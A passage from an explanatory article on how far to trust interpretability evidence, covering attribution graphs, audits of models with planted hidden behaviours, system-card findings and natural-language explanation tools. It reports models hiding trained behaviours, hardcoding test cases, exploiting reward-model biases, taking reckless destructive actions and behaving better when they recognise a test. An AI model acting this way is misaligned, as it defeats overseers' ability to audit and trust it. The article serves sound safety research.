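Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a method that displays part of what it leaves out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a replacement model in which labelled features take over the work of the MLPs. The replacement is far from perfect. Their largest one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence.)

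For each prompt they want to explain, they therefore build a *local* replacement model. Unlike the general one, it keeps the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and adds error nodes, one for each layer and token position, that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. An attribution graph shows how the input tokens, features and error nodes influence one another and the output.

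The match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes guarantee it. What matters is how much of the work they do. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so when the analyst traces a step back to one, the trail ends. Two scores measure this, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as follows:

- The **completeness score** takes each node and asks what share of its input comes from nodes other than error nodes. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output.
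- The **replacement score** is the share of influence that can be followed all the way from the input tokens to the output without meeting an error node.

Suppose the output depends on a chain of features, and every node in the chain gets 10% of its input from an error node. The completeness score is 90% however long the chain is. The replacement score falls as the chain gets longer. It is 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) for three steps and 59% for five. So a five-step explanation can score 90% on completeness even though about 41% of the influence on the output traces back to error nodes.

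On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an older design, whose features each write to only one layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. This is probably because the older design produces longer paths. On another prompt, its average path from input to output had 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the newer design.

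More recent figures are in a similar range. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these models, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902, averaged over 100 prompts, the best results among the four designs it compared. These numbers don't show a trend, because the models and prompts differ.

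A perfect score is also easy to get. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that using all of the model's own neurons in place of features gives a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph omits nothing from the MLPs, but no one could read it. A report therefore needs to give the replacement score together with the number of active units (360 features per token for *Cross-Layer TopK*) and some measure of whether their labels are accurate.

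Readers rarely see the graph that received the score. A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness changes with the number of nodes they keep:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in their case studies are smaller still. The researchers deliberately do not measure how sufficient these diagrams are, because the diagrams omit "boring" but necessary features, such as one indicating that the prompt is about maths. Omitting them is a sensible way to make a diagram readable, but it means the diagram has no score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes a similar gap in another group's work, where the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller than the ones they scored and had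 a faithfulness of 0.21.

### What the graphs miss

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graphs don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the interesting step, in which the model looked back for a word that followed "Aunt". A graph for the Mary and John sentence would presumably have the same gap, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. The researchers have since developed a way to decompose attention too.

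Ameisen and colleagues give two further examples. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. A replacement model is likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs, which are also the ones an auditor most needs explained. The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invents an answer, an analyst has to know that these features were off, but the graph omits them unless the analyst thinks to add them.

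Even the visible part may describe the replacement model better than the original. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for generating hypotheses. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer.

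In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The estimate is rough and the prompts were not a random sample, but a grader who reads one of these case studies should remember that other attempts failed. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, have since replicated and extended the work.

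The case studies also suggest that OR-like structures are common. Lindsey and colleagues describe parallel mechanisms as "the rule, not the exception". To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the model names the sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway depends on recognising Jordan, and another responds to the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. An explanation that cites only one of these pathways may be accurate but still a poor guide to what happens if someone blocks that pathway.

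### What a negative result is worth

All the omissions so far concern a behaviour that the analyst can observe. "We found no sign of deception" is a claim about a behaviour that nobody has observed, and its value depends on how often the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. By Bayes' rule, a negative result changes the odds that the behaviour is present as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

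The false-alarm rate is how often the tool flags a model that doesn't have the behaviour. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model is deceptive, and the tool finds nothing:

| Detection rate | Probability afterwards, no false alarms | Probability afterwards, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 58% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 35.5% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| 22.2% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

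The negative result nearly settles the question when the detection rate is 95%, but it changes almost nothing in the bottom row. If a tool's false alarm rate equals its detection rate, a negative result provides no evidence either way.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The three lower detection rates in the table are real. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then giving it one of two kinds of training not to confess.

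The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any matched. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Best tool: a second model writes varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
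| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Easiest targets (trained on documents, weaker training against confession), average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest targets (trained on conversations, stronger training against confession), average over tools | 22.2% |

Tools that look inside the model raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets. On targets with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest targets, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

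Some individual results were much better than the averages. In one group of targets, the agent identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see the features of a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with two tools that only vary the prompts, so access to the model's internals was not essential.

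Finding evidence was often easier than using it. On the model that hardcodes test cases, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to spend its time on false leads.

Repeating an audit may not make up for a low detection rate, because runs on the same model tend to fail together. If 16 runs each had an independent 22.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. But with chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and almost always missed other behaviours. Sixteen runs also produce 160 guesses, and an auditor who doesn't already know the answer has to decide which one to believe.

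AuditBench can't provide the formula's false-alarm rate, because every target has a hidden behaviour and the agent must always make ten guesses. Its detection rates may be higher than a real audit would achieve, since the agent knows there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind leaves traces that may be easier to detect than those of a fault that emerges gradually. But a more capable auditor would probably do better than Haiku 4.5.

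Earlier audits used human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective in a 2025 exercise, and that in another exercise, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. With so few teams and models, neither exercise gives a usable detection rate.

### Interpretability in system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had experimented with attribution graphs and other interpretability methods as part of its alignment assessment, which looks for harmful tendencies in the model. By June, such methods were contributing findings. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and writes that its interpretability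 analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic adds that the model often recognises that it is being tested but does not always say so.

The card for the 5.2 models goes further and counts such cases, according to cheema (2026) in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, the card gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers know that good behaviour in the audit is weaker evidence than it looks but can't tell how much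 to discount it.

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also makes an absence claim, stating that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The evidence behind the earlier, more reassuring assessment was evidently compatible with problems that came to light by other means, though this doesn't prove the July statement false.

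### How far to rely on it

The best argument for using interpretability evidence is that safety methods based on behaviour, as Barez and colleagues point out, are not robust to a model that behaves well only when it appears to matter. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. Still, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, evidence from inside the model might help where more tests of the same kind won't.

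Looking inside a model can also connect a hidden goal to a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score answers during training. Features for those biases were active in every conversation. The model had learned to follow a requested poem with a rhyme about having written it, and suppressing the features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the pathway through the hidden goal was weak, and several ordinary recipe features contributed more to the answer.

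These findings show that something is present, which takes only one good example that others can check by intervening. Failing to find anything is much weaker evidence, as Lindsey and colleagues insist. They see a significant chance that their method would miss a dangerous computation, so a clean result would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. The AuditBench results for the hardest targets support this view. So do the error nodes on the disguised malware request, since a model that hides a dangerous computation may well run it on inputs that the replacement model handles badly.

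A grader should therefore accept interpretability evidence for a problem more readily than evidence against one, and should grade a claim of absence only if it comes with a detection rate. "We found no sign of deception" could become "This procedure found planted deception in 22% of audits of models trained to hide it and raised a false alarm on 5% of models without it. It found nothing here." A reader who initially put the probability of deception at 10% would then lower it to about 8%.

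## Checking the wording of an explanation

The tests so far apply to lists of heads, edges or features. Most readers get a sentence instead, and its writer has to choose words that aren't in the list. Changing "L9H9 copies Mary's name" to "L9H9 suppresses Mary's name" would leave every ablation score the same.

### What a 99% wording score measures

Mahale compared two ways of describing the circuit in English, testing both on 30 sentences. The first fills in a fixed template. The second gives a language model the head names, attention percentages and GPT-2's confidence, and asks for a sentence or two. For the Mary and John example, the template explanation is that the answer comes from L9H9 and L9H6 attending to "Mary" and "copying the indirect object". The language model's explanation is that L9H9 gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John only 7.0%, "identifying Mary as the indirect object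 recipient".

The language model's explanations scored 99% for quality and the template's scored 60%. Each explanation could earn one point for each of five things:

1. naming specific heads;
2. including the actual attention percentages;
3. giving the predicted word correctly;
4. mentioning the indirect object, here Mary;
5. mentioning the subject, here John.

(The main text of the paper has a different list, which replaces the last two with referring to a mechanism and staying under 50 words. The published scores match the list above.)

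The predicted word and the indirect object are the same name in this task, so "Mary" counts for two points. The template could score at most 60%, because its wording includes neither percentages nor the subject. Mahale also describes a version with a slot for the percentage, which would have scored 80%.

The list requires only the predicted word and the percentages to be correct. "GPT-2 predicts 'Mary' because L9H9 gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John 7.0%, which lowers Mary's score" would get full marks, although L9H9 raises Mary's score. The template's sentence may even be more accurate than the language model's. Wang and colleagues found that L9H9 copies the name it attends to, which supports "copying", but Mahale did not test whether the head identifies anyone as a recipient. The language model's sentence also cites only one head, so the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of all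 six heads don't apply to it.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Researchers who label features usually compare the wording with the model's activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the automated version to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who applied it to neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. A language model read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a label. A second model then used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of other passages, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activity. Bills and colleagues warned that a label can score well by describing something that only occurs alongside what the neuron responds to. Such a label may fail on different data, as "age" would for the postcode unit in the loan model.

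Many current methods record two yes-or-no values for each input, whether it fits the label and whether the feature is active, but differ in how they combine these values. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats all these methods as measures of similarity between a label and a neuron.

The choice of measure matters a great deal when a label is rare. Suppose a feature responds to place names and is active on 500 of 10,000 texts. Its strongest examples all mention Vienna, so an analyst labels it "Vienna". Ten of the texts mention Vienna, and the feature is active on nine of them. These counts come from one of Yan and colleagues' simulations. The second column below reverses them for a feature that responds only to Vienna but is labeled "place names".

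| Measure | Too narrow: "Vienna" | Too broad: "place names" |
|---|---|---|
| Of the texts that fit the label, how many activate the feature | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 500 (1.8%) |
| Of the texts that activate the feature, how many fit the label | 9 of 500 (1.8%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Accuracy: texts on which label and feature agree | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Overlap: texts with both, divided by texts with either | 1.8% | 1.8% |

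A tester who tries only texts about Vienna will approve both the narrow label and the broad one. Accuracy doesn't help, because most texts neither fit the label nor activate the feature. Even a label that fits no text would be 95.0% accurate in the first case and 99.9% accurate in the second. Overlap reveals both mistakes. A few texts about Paris would also reveal them, because they activate the first feature but don't fit its label, and they fit the second label but don't activate its feature.

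### What the guarantees for labels assume

Yan and colleagues proved how far a measured similarity can be from the true one. For accuracy, the margin is:

margin = √( ln(2 × number of candidate labels ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × number of test inputs) )

Here δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate labels, 10,000 inputs and a δ of 5%, every label's measured accuracy is within 2.3 percentage points of its true accuracy. The label with the highest measured accuracy is therefore at most 4.6 points less accurate than the best label on the list. This margin is still too wide to distinguish "Vienna" from a label that fits nothing.

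Other measures use only some of the inputs. Only ten texts mention Vienna, so the 90% in the table has a margin of 73 points, which makes the guarantee useless for that label.

The theorem assumes that the list of candidate labels is finite and that test inputs are drawn independently from the population the claim covers. A language model that writes labels freely doesn't choose from a finite list, but a tester can solve this by settling on a label first and then scoring it on fresh inputs. The second assumption is harder to meet because few people know in advance what inputs a deployed model will receive.

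Yan and colleagues also measured how much the chosen label depends on the sample of test images. They resampled the images 100 times, chose a label each time, and kept the most frequent labels until these accounted for 95 of the 100 runs. A second theorem gives a minimum probability that this set includes the correct label, provided that the correct label is among the candidates and fits better than every rival by a known gap. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, two labelling methods returned their most common label in an average of 67% and 79% of runs.

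Yan and colleagues' own example of a bad explanation shows why those conditions matter. A neuron in a chest X-ray model is labeled "lung opacity" but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If "hospital markings" is not on the list, resampling can keep returning "lung opacity" and make the wrong label look stable. If every marked image also shows opacity and no other image does, the two labels fit equally well and there is no gap. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative set of images could make most of them wrong at once. The experiments cover only vision models.

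### Reasons that models give for their own answers

A language model can also explain its own answer, and people may take that explanation as a report of what happened inside the model. Eftekharizadeh reviews earlier tests in which researchers planted a hint in a question, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length mentioned such hints in only a minority of cases.

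Eftekharizadeh tested the explanations that models give after answering, using the questions in which an expert supposedly favoured a wrong option. Adding the expert's opinion made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, their explanations attributed the choice to the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases. So most of these explanations omit a large influence on the answers.

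But an omission in the text doesn't show whether the computation behind the explanation used the expert's opinion. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of such use in three ways, each with a control that should remove any effect that depends on which option the expert favoured.

| Apparent evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the opinion's effect on the explanation | Random parts of the same kind and layer | The top parts recovered 2.4 times as much in one set of questions but 1.85 times in another, below the preset minimum of 2 |
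| Copying activity from the answering step shifts the explanation step | Activity from a run in which the expert favoured another option | Almost equal shifts: 0.194 and 0.189 |
| Changing a direction that predicts the expert's option shifts the explanation step | A direction fitted to scrambled labels | The scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of the largest effect |

The last row is the scrambled-label result from earlier and comes from one Llama model. In the two Qwen models, the corresponding effects were absent or negligible. The largest was 0.28% of the shift produced by actually changing the expert's opinion.

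A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the two versions of the test that used a direction. Eftekharizadeh counts this as a pass because the rules were fixed in advance, but cautions that the intervention may have had a bigger effect simply because it was a bigger change. It changed the model's activity about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other. The effect was also only 0.05% of the shift from changing the opinion itself. In all four models, changing the option that the expert favoured also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so the experiment can't separate the two.

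These results justify a low grade for completeness, but not the conclusion that the models invent their explanations without using the real cause.

Testing whether a stated reason affects the answer is much easier, because the tester can change the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that `randomNum(10, 2)` in a short program returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The mistake probably came from the variable names "max" and "min". The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the variables "a" and "b". An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2.

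Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't seen in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker and mixed results, so success on yes-or-no predictions is not a good reason to trust a model's open-ended explanations.

### Tools that turn activity into text

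The newest tools have a language model describe a network's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents one. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that leads to a good reconstruction.

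Šekrst and Geld object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Some evidence supports this objection. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

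Lek and colleagues also measured how much of these tools' explanations is made up. They split each explanation into claims and had a language model check them against the studied model's input text. The table covers the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released. For the last column, they gave another language model only the explanation and had it answer questions about the input text, such as its topic or tense.

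| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three different names, all wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, where claims about themes were more often right than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several positions in the text were also more likely to be true.

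The percentages in the second column probably overstate the amount of invention. The checker compared claims with the text, so a correct claim about what the model expected next could count as unsupported. But a reader cannot tell which unsupported claims are correct.

It is unclear whether more training leads to more invented claims. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude models. Neither group found that better reconstruction reduced invented claims, so a high reconstruction score is no reason to raise an explanation's grade.

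Rewarding accuracy directly works better, but it can make explanations vague. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. For a list of music genres, the ordinary autoencoder described an indie music blog in Washington DC, while the one trained with this reward throughout produced "Music listing involving release or artist context". Using the reward only for a short final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness.

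However, the reward ignored claims that the judge couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. It therefore improves the statements a reader could verify from the text, but doesn't directly check the ones people use the tool to get.

Activation oracles are a related tool. They answer a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes invented reasons with complete confidence. (How far to trust confident wording is a matter for the next section.)

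Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help predict a model's behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the response. The agent predicted no better with a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or labelled features from a sparse autoencoder than without them. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

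The tools are more useful for generating hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's text repeatedly referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for and find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A grader could give that explanation a good grade because of the training examples, which anyone with access can inspect, but the autoencoder's text alone would not have justified that grade.

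### A test for each clause

The sentence that earned such high marks from Mahale contains at least four claims.

| Clause | Test | Change the wording if |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 predicts "Mary" | Rank every token in the vocabulary for this sentence | "Mary" only outscores "John" and another token ranks first |
| because of L9H9 | Ablate L9H9 alone, then other heads in the same layer | The other heads matter as much |
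| which gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John 7.0% | Read the figures from this run | They are averages or come from another sentence |
| identifying Mary as the recipient | Change the ending to "John got a drink from", so that Mary is the giver | L9H9 attends to Mary just as before |

The last test separates two descriptions that fit the original sentence equally well. If L9H9 attends to the recipient, it should stop attending to Mary once she is the giver. Under Wang and colleagues' account, it should still attend to her because her name occurs only once. If it does, "copying the name that isn't repeated" would be the better wording.

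Other kinds of explanation need different tests. For a feature label, the tester should include near misses, such as the texts about Paris. If a model gives a reason for its answer, the tester can remove that reason from the prompt and sample the answer many times. A claim from an autoencoder should first agree with the text and recur at neighbouring positions. It should then pass a test that doesn't rely on the autoencoder.

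Verbs such as "believes" and "knows" need particular care. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. The measure was generally higher on test prompts than on real conversations, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. Putting genuine user requests into benchmark format could test this. If the measure rose just as much, "the model detects benchmark formatting" would be a safer description than "the model believes it is being tested".

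## What the model's confidence says about an explanation

Mahale passed GPT-2's confidence to the language model that wrote the explanations. "Confidence" can refer to any of the four things in this table, and only the last is about the explanation. Readers who see a high confidence next to an explanation may still take it as support for the explanation.

| Quantity | What it describes | Example |
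|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | One output | The model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% |
| Calibration | The probabilities of many answers | Of the answers with a probability of 90%, nine in ten are right |
| Stated certainty | Words that the model writes | "I am 95% sure" |
| Uncertainty about the explanation | A measurement of the explanation | Comprehensiveness is between 17% and 27% |

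The model's confidence in an answer depends on which words are counted as candidates. The 49% from Wang and colleagues is a probability calculated over the whole vocabulary. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, Mahale's average logit difference of 3.36 gives "Mary" a probability of 97%.

Calibration compares probabilities with the truth, so it doesn't depend on how the model reached its answers. If 30% of a bank's borrowers default, a model that gives every borrower a 30% chance of default is perfectly calibrated, though it uses no information about any of them.

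### A correlation of 0.009

Mahale found a correlation of 0.009 between GPT-2 Small's confidence and the comprehensiveness of the explanation over 50 sentences, and concluded that users can't infer the quality of an explanation from the model's confidence. A correlation from so few sentences is imprecise. Fisher's transformation, which puts correlations on a scale where their errors are roughly normal, shows how imprecise:

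- z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.009) ÷ (1 − 0.009)) = 0.009
- standard error = 1 ÷ √(50 − 3) = 0.146
- 95% interval for z = 0.009 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or −0.277 to 0.295
- 95% interval for the correlation = −0.27 to 0.29

The real interval is probably a little wider, because Mahale used each pair of names in two sentences, but the result is still evidence against a strong linear relationship on sentences like these. Even if the correlation were 0.29, knowing the model's confidence would reduce the standard deviation of comprehensiveness only from 17.3 points to 16.6, too little to help much in grading one explanation.

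The result doesn't show that the two are unrelated. A study of 50 sentences has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.39 or larger. GPT-2 Small also got all 50 sentences right, so the sample has no cases where the model preferred the wrong name. If its confidence varied little across the sentences, the correlation would be small even if confidence mattered over a wider range. Mahale doesn't report how much confidence varied, or which probability "confidence" refers to.

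The formula for comprehensiveness causes another problem because it divides by the logit difference, which is itself a measure of confidence. Suppose ablating the six heads always lowered the logit difference by 0.74, which is 22% of 3.36. Comprehensiveness would be 37% for a sentence with a logit difference of 2, but 15% for one with a difference of 5. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that ablating the heads lowers the logit difference more on confident sentences, by just enough to keep the percentage steady.

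Comprehensiveness is also a poor proxy for faithfulness here, since six random heads scored higher on it than the six cited heads. Mahale's advice not to infer one from the other is sensible, but mainly because nobody has shown that the inference is reliable.

Glassbox, which Mahale also develops, includes a follow-up study of four models. Its documentation lists these correlations:

| Model | Correlation in the dry run |
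|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.032 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.054 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.096 |

The documentation labels these results as a dry run on synthetic data, in which the program loads no model. Although they look like a replication, they show that the code runs and are not evidence about any of the four models. Version 4.2.6 includes no results from a full run, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test with real models. The full study would use 100 prompts per model, fewer than the 126 that Glassbox's own calculator gives for detecting a correlation of 0.25.

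### Certainty that a model states in words

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how confident they were in their explanations. The models almost always reported 100%, and the average was 94.46%. In one example, the question is how many peaches Steven has if Jake has 17, which is 11 fewer than Steven. The answer is 28. The explanation, given with 100% confidence, assigns all the importance to "Jake", "Steven" and "peaches" and none to 17 and 11, the numbers needed to work out the answer.

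Tanneru and colleagues also measured confidence by the consistency of a model's explanations. They asked each question in ten wordings, or sampled five responses to the same wording, and checked how well the explanations agreed. Explanations that listed important words were more faithful when they were more consistent. The same was true of step-by-step reasoning on four of the five datasets.

This support is weaker than it sounds because the comparison has only five points, each the average for a whole dataset. A grader therefore can't use the result to decide which explanation within a dataset to trust. For the word lists, the two measures also overlap. Consistency meant the list stayed the same when the question was reworded, and faithfulness meant it changed only as expected when synonyms replaced the important words. The paper also reports that correct answers had more consistent explanations,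 but only 4 of its 20 tests of this were significant at the 5% level.

Newer models use more of the scale, though not always informatively. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models guess an author's age and compared their stated confidence with their correctness. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation, and it was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 barely varied its confidence, which had a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 5.2, so a strong correlation was hardly possible. Stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. One possible reason, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), is that such statements may reflect a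 learned style of communication.

### Confidence that tracks the explanation but not the answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model's stated confidence can be informative about its explanations. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model give an answer, an explanation and a confidence level. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. A faithful explanation should make the prediction more accurate.

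| Stated confidence | Share of predictions | Gain in accuracy from the explanation | First model's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 58% | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 2% | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

The models were right most often when they stated low confidence, but their explanations were least useful in those cases. "High confidence" would have misled a user who took it to mean that the answer was probably right.

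High-confidence explanations helped more than medium-confidence ones for all the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 models. The difference was large for Claude Opus 4.5 (16.8 points against 8.9) and Gemini 3 Pro (13.3 against 4.7). Results were mixed for the smaller open models, and for Qwen3-8B the medium-confidence explanations helped more (11.7 against 9.2).

Factors other than faithfulness may explain some of this pattern. Explanations helped far more on some of the seven datasets than on others. If models also stated high confidence more often on those datasets, the pooled figures would show a correlation even if confidence didn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones within any dataset. Unsure models may also give different answers when asked the same question twice, and no explanation could fully predict those answers. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations gave 36% of the possible improvement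 in accuracy, while knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would give only 78%.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared reasoning in eight languages and found that it was more faithful in languages with fewer resources, such as training text, where the models were also less confident of their final answers. Perhaps a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can produce the answer without it. The paper concludes that confidence explains part of the variation within each type of task, but not why the trend differs between knowledge and reasoning tasks.

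These studies measured faithfulness in different ways, and Sun warns that conclusions can depend on the measure, the task and the model. Anyone using confidence as a sign of faithfulness would have to validate it for the particular model, task and measure.

### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

Statistical uncertainty is the only kind of "confidence" that concerns the explanation. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining individual predictions, create many variants of a case by switching inputs on and off. They run the model on each variant and fit a formula that adds up a weight for each input. These weights are the explanation, and they can change considerably between runs because the variants are chosen at random.

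Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built Bayesian versions called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. These start from weak assumptions about the weights and update them with the model's outputs:

model's output = sum of (weight × input) + error

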